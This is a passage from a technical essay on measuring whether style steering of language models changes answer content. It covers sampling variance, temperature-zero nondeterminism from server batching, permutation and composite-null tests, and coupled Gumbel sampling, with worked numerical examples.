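They also asked eight people which style controls they would like for each prompt. On Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, 72.8% of the directions matched a control someone had asked for. The matching was fairly generous, counting two labels as the same if their embedding similarity was at least 0.65, so "snarkiness" could match "sarcasm". In one run where they tried several thresholds, 62.5% of the directions matched at 0.65 and 25% matched exactly.

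The result also depends on the model. On DeepSeek-7B-Chat, only 35.3% of the directions matched, and the samples differed mainly in structure and formatting. Mallavarapu and Gu didn't control for length or formatting on any model, so some directions with a style label may partly reflect longer answers or more bullet points. Still, the Qwen results are decent evidence that sampling alone can make an answer more or less formal.

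Their control comparison is more directly relevant to the self-similarity baseline. They applied the same analysis to ordinary text embeddings of the answers, the kind of vectors that a similarity score uses. The main directions in these embeddings mostly reflected length and shared vocabulary, and only 38.4% matched a requested style. Part of the gap between a baseline of 0.80 and a perfect 1 may therefore come from answers that make the same points at different lengths.

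Steered answers vary in this way too. An edit that holds every answer to one style could remove some of the ordinary variation in formality and raise $b$ above $a$. The distance would then include both the loss of variety and the change of style.

### Noise within a prompt and variation across prompts

A test has many prompts, and an edit may do more damage on some than on others. Suppose that each answer gets its own content score, such as the share of required facts that it includes. For each of $n$ prompts, the evaluator averages the scores of $k$ answers from each model and subtracts one average from the other. The variance of the mean difference over all the prompts is

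$$\frac{V_{\text{between}} + V_{\text{within}}/k}{n}$$

$V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the true difference across prompts. $V_{\text{within}}$ is the sampling variance of the difference between one answer from each model to the same prompt. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured difference.

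With $V_{\text{between}} = 0.01$ and $V_{\text{within}} = 0.04$, the formula gives:

| Prompts | Answers per prompt from each model | Total answers from each model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 0.011 |
| 400 | 2 | 800 | 0.009 |
| 400 | 10 | 4,000 | 0.006 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 4,000 | 0.004 |

With 400 prompts and one answer each, the margin of error is about 0.022, so a measured loss of 0.02 would fall within it. Ten answers per prompt reduce the margin to about 0.012, and the same loss would exceed it. More answers help only up to a point, because the standard error for 400 prompts can't fall below 0.005. For the same total of 4,000 answers, 2,000 prompts with two answers each give a smaller margin than 400 prompts with ten. But good prompts are hard to write, and if people also have to list the required facts for each one, sampling more answers to fewer prompts may take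 less work.

The formula comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger hypothetical set. This suits an evaluator who wants to know how an edit will affect responses to future users' questions. If only these 400 prompts matter, $V_{\text{between}}$ drops out and only sampling noise remains.

Miller recommends paired comparison, which means subtracting the two models' scores prompt by prompt. Some prompts are hard for both models, and subtraction removes this shared difficulty. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the two models' expected scores on a prompt, then

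$$V_{\text{between}} = \text{Var}(x_A) + \text{Var}(x_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(x_A, x_B)$$

A steered model and its unedited version will probably find many of the same prompts hard, so the covariance should be large.

In Miller's worked example, a test with 198 right-or-wrong questions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 13.2 percentage points with one answer per question, and of 7.5 points with ten. (The example appears to contain a slip. It sets $V_{\text{between}}$ to 1/9, but the stated correlation of 0.5 gives 1/12, which would make the figures about 12.9 and 6.8.)

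The formula assumes that the prompts are independent. Related prompts carry less information than the same number of independent ones. Miller found that allowing for this roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. The Shakespearean dialogue in the DRESS test may have a similar problem if many of the lines come from the same scenes.

Several answers to one prompt aren't independent observations of the edit's effect. Miller advises averaging them first, then calculating the standard error from the $n$ prompt averages. This also works for the distance $a + b - 2c$. The evaluator can calculate one distance per prompt and use the spread of those distances to estimate the standard error. Ten answers from each model give 100 cross-comparisons, but each answer appears in ten of them, so treating the comparisons as independent would make the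 result look far too precise.

### How large each kind of noise is

Wang measured both kinds of noise on tests of mathematics and programming. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from sampling answers, so $V_{\text{between}}$ was typically less than a quarter of $V_{\text{within}}$. The values of 0.01 and 0.04 used above are therefore at the edge of this range.

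Pairing and repeated sampling work best together. For HumanEval, a test with 164 programming questions, Wang gives the smallest difference between two typical models that would be statistically significant:

| Analysis | One answer per question | Averaged over many answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 8 points | 2–4 points |

In another case, Wang compared two models during training that had started from the same parameters. The question part of the standard error was only about a sixth of the sampling part. A steered model is also closely related to its unedited version, so repeated sampling might help just as much. But a style edit could damage responses to some prompts far more than others, for instance those that give exact instructions rather than make small talk, which would raise $V_{\text{between}}$.

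Temperature also affects how much of the variation comes from sampling noise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, sampling noise was larger than variation across questions at temperature 0.8 but smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise.

Estimating $V_{\text{between}}$ from a few answers per prompt needs a correction much like the one for self-comparisons, because leftover sampling noise gets counted as variation across prompts. With five answers per question on MATH500, Wang's uncorrected estimate was off by about 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions.

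All of Wang's data come from tests that mark answers right or wrong. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on other kinds of score. The researchers asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, using ten versions of the prompt and collecting 100 answers to each. Differences among repeated answers accounted for 10.56% of the variance in originality, which an automated system scored, and 33.70% of the variance in the number of ideas. The choice of prompt accounted for only 4.22% of the variance in the number of ideas, so someone comparing two prompts with one answer each could easily mistake noise for an effect.

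When two models are compared on the same prompts, the counterpart of $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance from some models responding to a particular prompt more than others do. In this experiment it was 12.07% for originality and, by subtraction, about 11% for the number of ideas. Sampling noise was therefore slightly smaller than this variance for originality but about three times as large for the number of ideas. Going from one answer per prompt to ten would cut the standard error by about 24% for originality and 44% for the number of ideas. The ten prompts were all versions of one request, so unrelated questions might give a different balance. An evaluator could check this with a small pilot, using several answers to each of a few dozen prompts, before deciding how many answers to generate.

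## What temperature-zero decoding removes and what it leaves

Many evaluators avoid repeated sampling by setting the temperature to zero, as Ma and colleagues did for DRESS. Each model then gives one answer per prompt, which keeps the compute low. The answers don't depend on random draws, so another researcher should be able to reproduce the result.

Decoding at temperature zero saves the most when scoring is expensive. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, and three LLM judges scored how much of the meaning survived. They ran the full translation test only at temperature zero, because adding three runs at each model's default temperature would have roughly quadrupled the cost.

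### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits after every step. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8 and then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. In a more extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), adding the same eight numbers in different orders gave 102 different results.

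A language model's token scores come from sums with thousands of terms, and the order of addition can depend on what else the server is processing. Servers process several users' requests together as a batch, which makes better use of the GPU (the chip that runs the model). Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, explain the effect with a request that needs the sum of four numbers. If this request is alone in the batch, the GPU may split the work between two of its processors and get $(a+b)+(c+d)$. With four requests in the batch, each processor can take whole requests, so one processor adds all four numbers in turn and gets $((a+b)+c)+d$. The two results can differ in their last digits.

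Thinking Machines Lab argues that answers vary at temperature zero because the number of other requests being processed varies unpredictably. A question sent at a busy time may join a larger batch than the same question sent at night, and so go through a different sequence of additions. The lab argues that a common explanation, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, doesn't apply to ordinary text generation. It shows that repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result every time.

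Rounding differences usually have no visible effect. But if two tokens have almost the same score, a rounding difference can reverse their order and so change the rest of the answer.

### The Feynman experiment

Thinking Machines Lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. Two answers picked at random would therefore match word for word less than 8% of the time.

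All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 gave it as "New York City". That difference hardly matters, since Queens is part of New York City, but the post doesn't measure how far the 80 distinct texts differed in meaning. For this prompt, a 100-token answer would have been the same every time, so this variation is less of a concern for evaluators who use short answers.

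Thinking Machines Lab then switched to batch-invariant software, which adds the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence that batching caused the variation, at least on this system.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the token probabilities behind such splits. They ran four models on four types of GPU, put each test question into batches of 2, 4, 8 or 16, and repeated each set-up 50 times. At every step, they measured the probabilities of the ten most probable tokens. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01% across the 50 runs, while roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and much larger for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

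The softmax function accounts for this pattern. With two candidate tokens, a small change $\epsilon$ in the gap between their scores changes the first token's probability $p$ by about

$$p(1-p)\,\epsilon$$

which is $0.25\epsilon$ at $p = 0.5$ but only about $0.01\epsilon$ at $p = 0.99$. Fu and colleagues found that the scores themselves varied by similar amounts at all probabilities.

The variation grew with batch size but was much the same for every model and GPU. Fu and colleagues therefore suggest a single run may be enough to estimate how sensitive a model's answers are. In a steering test, an evaluator could record the gap between the top two tokens at each step and flag any answer that depends on a small gap.

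These differences can also affect average scores. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, asked Qwen3-235B for details that the supplied documents did not contain. At temperature zero, the model invented answers 24.0% of the time on one server and 21.6% on another with the same type of GPU. A researcher who ran the unedited model on the first server and the steered model on the second could mistake this gap for an effect of steering. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that changing the number or version of the GPUs can also change temperature-zero answers. The problem is worst for reasoning models, which write many intermediate steps before answering.

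### The cost of repeatable answers

Exact repeatability slows a server down, though the slowdown has shrunk. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, standard software took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short texts, the first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42. Zhao and colleagues later found that batch-invariant software cut the amount of text a server could produce by up to 74%. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed repeatability cut the output of its whole batch of 11 requests by 56%.

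A faster solution is to keep the batch size constant. The CoRun system fills empty places with padding while the model generates text, so the GPU always splits the sums the same way. It produced 15% to 324% more text than batch-invariant software. *BlockLock* (2026) reports that a similar approach adds only 5.4–6.9% to the running time of standard software, whereas batch-invariant software more than doubles it. *Detent* (2026) describes a third method, which prevents the batch from affecting the choice of GPU routines and runs at close to normal speed.

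Researchers who steer an open-weight model on their own machines can therefore get repeatable answers with fairly little overhead. CoRun's guarantee covers only one combination of hardware, software and model settings, however, so the answers could change after a software update. Users of commercial services usually have no guarantee. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that results at temperature 0 "will not be fully deterministic". The lack of a guarantee mainly affects tests of style prompts, since adding a steering vector requires access to the model's internals.

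### Whether the greedy answer is typical

A perfectly repeatable answer may still be unlike most of the answers that the model gives at its normal temperature.

In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured how temperature affects success rates on questions about programming, mathematics and what people in a story believe. They typically drew 1,500 answers to each question at each of 16 or more temperatures. On some questions, the success rate started at 100% and fell as the temperature rose. On others, it started at zero, peaked at a higher temperature and then fell. Many of these peaks were very close to temperature zero, so slight randomness was often enough to produce a correct answer when the greedy answer was wrong. The lowest temperature they sampled was 0.075, so the result at exactly zero seems to be partly an inference.

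Miller's reason for advising against a lower temperature is that it can move the variance elsewhere or bias the average. The first example is a true-or-false test in which the model answers with a single token. At temperature 1, its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, it is always right on questions where that chance was above a half and always wrong on the rest. The variance per question is then:

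| | Temperature 1, one answer | Temperature 1, ten answers | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation across questions | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| Sampling noise | 1/6 | 1/60 | 0 |
| Total | 1/4 | 1/10 | 1/4 |

Temperature zero removes the sampling noise but increases the variation between questions by the same amount, so with one answer per question it is as noisy as temperature 1. Collecting more answers per question reduces the total noise at temperature 1 but not at temperature zero, where repeating the test gives the same answers.

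In the second example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across questions from 1/3 to 1. The average score at temperature 1 is 2/3, but three-quarters of the questions have a chance above 1/2, so the score at temperature zero is 3/4. (The paper mistakenly gives the share of correct answers at temperature zero as 1/4, though its average of 3/4 is right.) The variance across questions rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. Including sampling noise, the total variance for one answer per question is 2/9 at temperature 1 and 3/16 at temperature zero. The temperature-zero score is slightly less noisy here, but it estimates the wrong quantity for anyone interested in how the model behaves at temperature 1.

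### How much the temperature changes real scores

Miller's examples show what can happen, and Burkert and colleagues tested how large the change is for real models by comparing temperature zero with default settings on translation and on judging whether sentences contained a grammatical error. Each comparison used about 600 items in six languages. They ran an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. The two settings passed if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lay within 0.05 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1.

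The table gives the score at the default setting minus the score at temperature zero.

| Model | Grammar | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.034 (failed) | −0.003 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.017 | +0.005 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.001 | +0.003 |
| Grok 4.3 | −0.001 | −0.033 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | +0.019 | −0.040 (failed) |

Four of the five models passed on each task, so temperature zero is often a reasonable guide to a model's average score. Whether it is accurate enough depends on the size of the effect under study. Grok passed on translation, but its confidence interval ran from −0.046 to −0.020, so its translations almost certainly kept slightly less meaning at the default setting. A margin of 0.05 would be too wide for an evaluator trying to detect a 0.03 loss from steering.

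A steering study also needs the difference between two models to stay the same when the temperature changes, which these tests don't check directly. On translation, Qwen scored 0.040 lower at its default setting and Gemini scored 0.005 higher, so the gap between them changed by 0.045. A steered model and its unedited version are much more alike than Qwen and Gemini, so they would probably respond to temperature more similarly, but a style edit could also make one more sensitive to it than the other.

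Average accuracy can also hide large changes in how consistently a model answers. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models each multiple-choice question ten times and counted an answer as consistent if at least nine of the ten choices agreed. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 lowered the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct only from 64.5% to 61.6%, but it lowered the share of questions with consistent answers from 79% to 50%. They didn't test temperature zero.

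Roig's results on document questions favour temperature zero more than the paper's discussion suggests. Roig tested 35 open-weight models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Temperature zero gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of the 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. One of the higher temperatures produced the fewest invented answers in 53% of cases, which Roig treats as evidence that temperature zero can make most models invent more. But three of the four settings were above zero, so one of them would have done best about 75% of the time if temperature made no difference.

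The evidence on endless repetition is much stronger. At temperature zero, a model that starts repeating itself may never stop, because the next token in the loop keeps getting the highest score. Sampling occasionally picks a different token and breaks the loop. Roig counted answers that ran to the maximum length:

| Model | Length of documents in tokens | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
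| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 14.05% | 2.05% |
| GLM 4.6 | 200,000 | 4.64% | 0.14% |
| GLM 4.7 | 200,000 | 2.59% | 0.05% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32,000 | 3.23% | 0.20% |

Most models had almost no such failures when given 32,000 tokens of documents, and style-steering tests normally use much shorter prompts. But Roig didn't test steered models. An edit that makes certain phrases more probable could plausibly cause loops even after a short prompt, and some of those loops might never appear at the temperature customers use.

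### When a tiny edit changes the whole answer

Even if the server is repeatable and the average scores are representative, a difference between two greedy answers can greatly exaggerate the effect of an edit. Suppose the unedited model begins its answer about the sea with "Rivers" at probability 0.501 and "Rain" at 0.499, and each word leads to one fixed answer. The "Rivers" answer explains evaporation, while the "Rain" answer mentions vents on the sea floor. A slight style edit changes the probabilities to 0.499 and 0.501, so greedy decoding switches from the "Rivers" answer to the "Rain" answer.

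At temperature zero, the unedited model always explains evaporation and the steered model never does. An evaluator would probably conclude that steering had removed one fact and added another. At temperature 1, steering lowers the share of answers that explain evaporation from 50.1% to 49.9%, a change no user would notice.

If the two answers have an embedding similarity of 0.70, the measures from the previous section come out as follows:

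| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-similarity of the unedited model, $a$ | 1 | 0.85 |
| Self-similarity of the steered model, $b$ | 1 | 0.85 |
| Similarity between the models, $c$ | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Squared distance, $a + b - 2c$ | 0.60 | 0.0000024 |

At temperature 1, the two scores differ by only $\ln(0.501/0.499)$, or about 0.004, so raising the score of "Rain" by slightly more than that would reverse their order. The method from An and colleagues adds 1.5 to the scores of the tokens it favours, about 375 times as much. Rounding differences on a busy server might also reverse the order, in which case the unedited model would sometimes choose different tokens for the same prompt.

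A longer answer gives an edit more chances to change a token choice. If an edit had a 0.5% chance of changing each choice, a 200-token answer would have about a 37% chance of staying the same. Some changes would be harmless, like the choice between "Queens, New York" and "New York City", but others would lead to different facts.

Averaging over many prompts reduces the effect of reversed close token choices on some measures but not others. If the evaluator counts the required facts in each answer, some reversals will remove a fact and others will add one, so their effects on the average tend to cancel. They don't cancel in embedding similarity, because any change to the answer lowers the score below its maximum. Part of the gap between DRESS's similarity of 73.3 and a perfect 100 could therefore come from these reversals. On a repeatable server, the unedited model gives the same greedy answer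 to a prompt every time, so a self-similarity baseline at temperature zero can't show how large that part is.

### When greedy answers hide the damage

A style edit can also do serious harm without changing the greedy answer. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and the unedited model warns of the danger in 99% of its sampled answers. After an edit that makes it more cheerful, the model gives the warning in 80% and says the combination is fine in the other 20%. If the first token determines which answer the model gives, both models give the warning at temperature zero. An evaluator comparing greedy answers would find no loss of content, however many times they repeated the comparison. Ten sampled answers from the steered model would have about an 89% chance of including at least one false reassurance.

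When a single token determines the answer, Miller recommends using its probability directly instead of generating text. This would show the fall from 0.99 to 0.80 in the medicine example without sampling noise, and that the probability of "Rivers" had barely changed in the sea example. In a longer answer, whether the model mentions a fact can depend on many earlier tokens, so the evaluator normally has to sample whole answers. Coupled generation, which uses the same random numbers for both models, can remove some of the noise from that comparison.

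### Where temperature zero is useful

Temperature zero is the right setting for a test if the finished product will also use it. A pharmacy chatbot that always ran at temperature zero would give users the warning about the two medicines, and the 20% of bad sampled answers would matter much less. (The chatbot would still need tests with differently worded questions, since a small change in the prompt could make the bad answer the most probable one.)

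Temperature-zero decoding is also useful for finding software errors. On a machine that gives repeatable results, a researcher can run the steering code with the strength set to zero and check that every answer matches the unedited model's. Any mismatch must come from the code or the way it runs, because there is no steering. Decoding at temperature zero also lets the researcher screen many steering strengths with little compute, since garbled text will often show up in a single answer. The researcher can then sample repeatedly at the few strengths that look promising.

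Repeating a temperature-zero test is a poor way to estimate uncertainty. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports a difference more than 30 times the standard deviation across three such runs. As the paper explains, the standard deviation was small because the runs differed only through the behaviour of the server, so the ratio doesn't have its usual meaning. A steering study that relied on repeated greedy runs could likewise report very small error bars for an effect that came from a few choices between almost equally likely tokens.

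Burkert and colleagues found that some reasoning models accept only their default temperature when reasoning is switched on, so they left the temperature out of those requests. They still reported the results under temperature zero, but marked them with an asterisk. Without a note like this, a reader could mistake a sampled answer for a greedy one. An evaluator using such a model still has to deal with sampling noise.

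## Repeated and coupled sampling as ways to isolate the edit

If a product samples its answers at random, a test of it should too, and the evaluator must then distinguish the effect of steering from random variation. The evaluator can collect several answers from both the steered and unsteered models and test whether the two sets could have come from the same model. The evaluator can also give both models the same random numbers, so that chance affects them equally.

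### Shuffling the answers

For a steered model and a single prompt, the permutation test from Rauba and colleagues has these steps:

1. Draw $k$ answers from the unedited model and $k$ from the steered model.
2. Compute the similarity of every pair of unedited answers ($k(k-1)/2$ pairs) and of every unedited answer with every steered one ($k^2$ pairs).
3. Measure how different these two collections of similarities are, and call the result $T$. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and reaches a fixed maximum when they don't overlap.
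4. Pool all $2k$ answers, deal them at random into two new sets of $k$, and compute $T$ again. Repeat this $B$ times.
5. Count how many of the shuffled values are at least as large as the original one. If there are $C$ of them, the p-value is $(1+C)/(1+B)$.

If steering does nothing, the labels "unedited" and "steered" are arbitrary, so the original $T$ should look like the values of $T$ from shuffled labels. A small p-value means that few shuffles give a $T$ at least as extreme as the original.

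The test shuffles the answers rather than the similarities between them because the similarities aren't independent. With ten answers from each model, one odd unedited answer lowers 9 of the 45 similarities within the unedited set and 10 of the 100 across the two sets. Shuffling the similarities would treat that one answer as 19 separate pieces of evidence. Shuffling the answers also requires no further text from either model.

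The number of answers sampled from each model limits how small the p-value can be. With two answers from each model ($k=2$), there are only six ways to split the four answers into two equal sets, so the test can never be significant at the 5% level. With three answers from each there are 20 ways, and with five there are 252.

Testing many prompts separately requires more answers per prompt. Out of 400 prompts, about 20 would be significant at the 5% level even if steering did nothing. The Bonferroni correction, which Rauba and colleagues suggest, divides the 5% by the number of tests. The p-value for each prompt would then have to be at most 0.000125, which requires at least eight answers from each model and about 8,000 shuffles. An evaluator who only needs a result for the whole test set can instead average $T$ over the prompts and shuffle within each prompt, which gives a single p-value.

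$T$ does not include the similarities among the steered answers, so the test may fail to detect that a model has become more repetitive. Using the squared distance $a+b-2c$ as $T$ would avoid this, and the shuffling works the same way.

### Doctors, comedians and the choice of encoder

Rauba and colleagues tried the test on a healthcare question, with and without an instruction such as "Act as a doctor". They expected medical roles to leave the answers alone and other roles to change them. The table gives $T$, with an asterisk where $p < 0.05$. The first two columns use OpenAI's ada-002 encoder and the third uses one called Jasper. (The paper doesn't name the model behind the Jasper results, but the ada-002 figures printed beside them match GPT-3.5.)

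| Role | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, Jasper encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.07* |
| Nurse | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.03* |
| Medical practitioner | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.05* |
| Medical supervisor | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.09* |
| Comedian | 0.32* | 0.24 | 0.36* |
| Robot from the future | 0.15 | 0.26* | 0.04* |
| Reviewer for a machine-learning conference | 0.28* | 0.28* | 0.14* |
| Child | 0.27 | 0.33* | 0.48* |

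Both models are old, and current ones may respond to roles differently, but the results still show how the test works. With GPT-4, the comedian role had a significant effect and the doctor role did not. The doctor role's $T$ of 0.22 has to be compared with the shuffled values, because two finite collections of similarities never match exactly, so $T$ is above zero even when nothing has changed.

With the Jasper encoder and two others, all eight roles had a significant effect, including the doctor. Rauba and colleagues describe significance as fairly consistent across ways of measuring the distance, but all four medical roles were also significant under three of the six measures they tried. The order of the effects was more consistent. With every encoder except ada-002, the comedian and child roles had far larger effects than any medical role.

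A result that isn't significant is weak evidence that nothing changed. In another experiment, which is closer to a steering test, the researchers kept the prompt fixed and replaced GPT-4 with other models. Only two, SmolLM and Llama-3.1, differed significantly from GPT-4. The others probably also answer differently from GPT-4, and a larger sample would likely have shown it. Similarly, when the prompts were 800 tokens or longer, even the comedian role had no significant effect.

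A significant result isn't evidence of lost content either, since a model steered to sound like a comedian could give exactly the same medical advice with jokes added. Style steering is supposed to change the answers, so a test for any change will often confirm only that the steering worked.

### Treating harmless differences as no change

Collecting more answers makes this problem worse, because a large enough sample will detect differences that nobody cares about. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether the statistician RA Fisher was great and allowed only yes or no. The model answered yes 87.0% of the time for "RA Fisher" and 94.8% for "R.A. Fisher". With 168,700 answers to each version, chance could not explain the gap. (One caption in the paper ends the second question with "a great man" instead of "great", so the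 dots may not be the only cause.)

Acharyya and colleagues therefore use a composite null hypothesis, which widens "no change" to cover a whole set of acceptable cases. The user lists wordings of a question that ought to count as equivalent. The test samples $m$ of them, collects $r$ answers to each, and estimates the share of yes answers, $\hat p_j$, for each wording $j$. It does the same for the new question, whose share is $\hat p'$, and computes

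$$T = \min_j |\hat p_j - \hat p'|$$

It reports a change only if $T$ is above a tolerance $\epsilon$. A new question therefore passes if its answers are close to those for at least one acceptable wording.

The test needs enough wordings to cover the acceptable range. Suppose the true shares for acceptable wordings are spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6, and the tolerance is 0.05. For a harmless question at the very edge, with a share of 0.6, each sampled wording has a 75% chance of being more than 0.05 away. All nine of nine wordings would be that far away with a probability of $0.75^9$, or about 0.075, so nine are enough to keep false alarms below 10%. If the range runs from $a$ to $b$ and the permitted rate of false alarms is $\alpha$, the requirement is

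$$m \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln\left(1 - \frac{\epsilon}{b-a}\right)}$$

This assumes the shares are known exactly. Estimating them takes many answers per wording, and $r$ has to grow faster than $m^2$ for the guarantees to hold.

For the Fisher question, the researchers built dozens of acceptable wordings by varying the title, the form of the name and the verb. The composite test greatly reduced the unwanted alarms about "R.A. Fisher". It could still detect when "geneticist" replaced "statistician", and it detected "eugenicist" more reliably. One run with a budget of 5 million answers used 26 wordings, about 192,000 answers to each and a tolerance of 0.085. The whole experiment took about 20 million prompts, 100 hours on one GPU and $200, although each answer was only a single word.

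The theory covers only yes-or-no answers. For open-ended text, Acharyya and colleagues ran only an ordinary test of equality on descriptions of why Fisher was great. That test also flagged the dots in "R.A." undesirably often. They leave a composite version for open-ended answers to future work.

### A style-only control

In a steering test, the harmless differences are those of style. An evaluator could represent them by rewriting the unedited model's answers in the target style without changing their content, then comparing the steered answers with these rewrites. This application of the composite test is a proposal, as no published steering study seems to have used such a control.

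The closest study is *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which steers models from English into Chinese. It compares unsteered, prompted and steered outputs, and the evaluator doesn't know which is which. But a model prompted to write in Chinese composes a new answer, which may make different points from the English one, whereas rewriting an existing answer keeps the points fixed.

For each prompt, the evaluator would draw two batches of answers from the unedited model and have another language model rewrite one batch in, say, Shakespearean English. The batches should be separate because an answer is more similar to its own rewrite than to an independent answer. The evaluator would then check every rewrite against its original, for example by listing the claims in each. It would be better to repair faulty rewrites than to discard them, because long answers with many facts are probably the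 hardest to rewrite, and discarding them would leave the control with simpler content than the unedited model usually produces. The rewrites should also match the steered answers in style strength.

Let $s$ and $t$ again be the style and content parts of the move in the average answer vector. The steered answers average $\mu_0 + s + t$ and a perfect set of rewrites would average $\mu_0 + s$, so the squared distance between them would be

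$$|(\mu_0 + s + t) - (\mu_0 + s)|^2 = |t|^2$$

which contains no style term. Here are two invented cases in which the plain comparison gives the same result:

| Squared distance | Mostly style | Style and content |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers to steered answers | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Plain answers to rewrites | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Rewrites to steered answers | 0.02 | 0.14 |

In practice the style terms won't cancel completely, because GPT-4's Shakespearean English differs from that of a small steered model. To allow for this, the evaluator can apply the composite null by collecting several sets of rewrites, perhaps from two language models and a person, and measuring the distance from the steered answers to the nearest set. If the sets of rewrites are typically 0.03 from each other, a distance of 0.02 is unremarkable, but 0.14 is too large for differences between rewriters to explain.

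The evaluator should also check that the measure can detect lost content, by deleting one fact from each rewrite and seeing how much the distance changes. If it hardly changes, a small distance for the steered model is weak evidence that steering preserved meaning. Rauba and colleagues used a similar pair of checks on medical prompts. They made some changes that should not affect the advice, such as a different patient name, and others that should, such as a different cholesterol level, and counted how often the test detected each kind.

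### Giving both models the same random numbers

Repeated sampling measures the noise, but coupled sampling can remove much of it. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of comparing a model with an identical copy. If the two sample independently, some of their answers will differ, and it may take many answers to establish that they are equally accurate. If they use the same random numbers, the two always give identical answers.

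Their method uses the Gumbel-max sampler. At each step, it draws a separate random number $U_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary and picks

$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_i\,(\log p_i + U_i)$$

The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, which a computer can sample by drawing $V$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and calculating $-\ln(-\ln V)$. The sampler then picks token $i$ with probability exactly $p_i$, so it gives the same distribution of answers as ordinary sampling. Coupled generation uses the same values of $U_i$ for both models.

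In the sea example, the unedited model's probabilities for "Rivers", "Rain" and "Salt" were 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Suppose steering changes them to 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. One draw of the noise might give:

| Token | Shared noise | Unedited model | Steered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | −0.40 | −0.41 − 0.40 = −0.81 | −0.60 − 0.40 = −1.00 |
| Rain | 1.30 | −1.41 + 1.30 = −0.11 | −1.05 + 1.30 = 0.25 |
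| Salt | 0.20 | −2.41 + 0.20 = −2.21 | −2.30 + 0.20 = −2.10 |

Both models start with "Rain", although "Rivers" is the most probable token for each. Over all possible draws, they would pick the same token about 88% of the time, compared with 46% if they sampled independently.

It would be simpler to share one random number between 0 and 1 and give each token its own part of the range, but the result would depend on the order of the tokens. With the order used here, 0.905 gives "Rain" for the unedited model and "Salt" for the steered one, even though steering raised the probability of "Rain" by a larger factor than that of "Salt". With Gumbel noise, the choice can move from one token to another only if the edit favours the second token more, a property called counterfactual stability.

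Coupling also avoids the exaggeration that temperature-zero decoding can cause. In the earlier example, steering changed the probability of "Rivers" from 0.501 to 0.499. Two coupled models at temperature 1 would give different answers only 0.2% of the time, which fairly reflects the edit's effect.

### How much coupling saves

Let $X$ be the unedited answer's score on a prompt, such as the share of required facts it includes. Let $Y$ be the score of the steered answer generated with the same noise, and $Y'$ the score of one generated with independent noise. For a single prompt,

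$$\text{Var}(X - Y') = \text{Var}(X - Y) + 2\,\text{Cov}(X, Y)$$

If the same noise tends to help or hurt both models, the covariance is positive and the coupled difference is less noisy. The average difference is the same either way. (The paper also states the identity for a randomly chosen prompt, but the covariance then has to be calculated within each prompt and averaged. Otherwise it includes the shared difficulty of the prompts, which an ordinary paired comparison already removes.)

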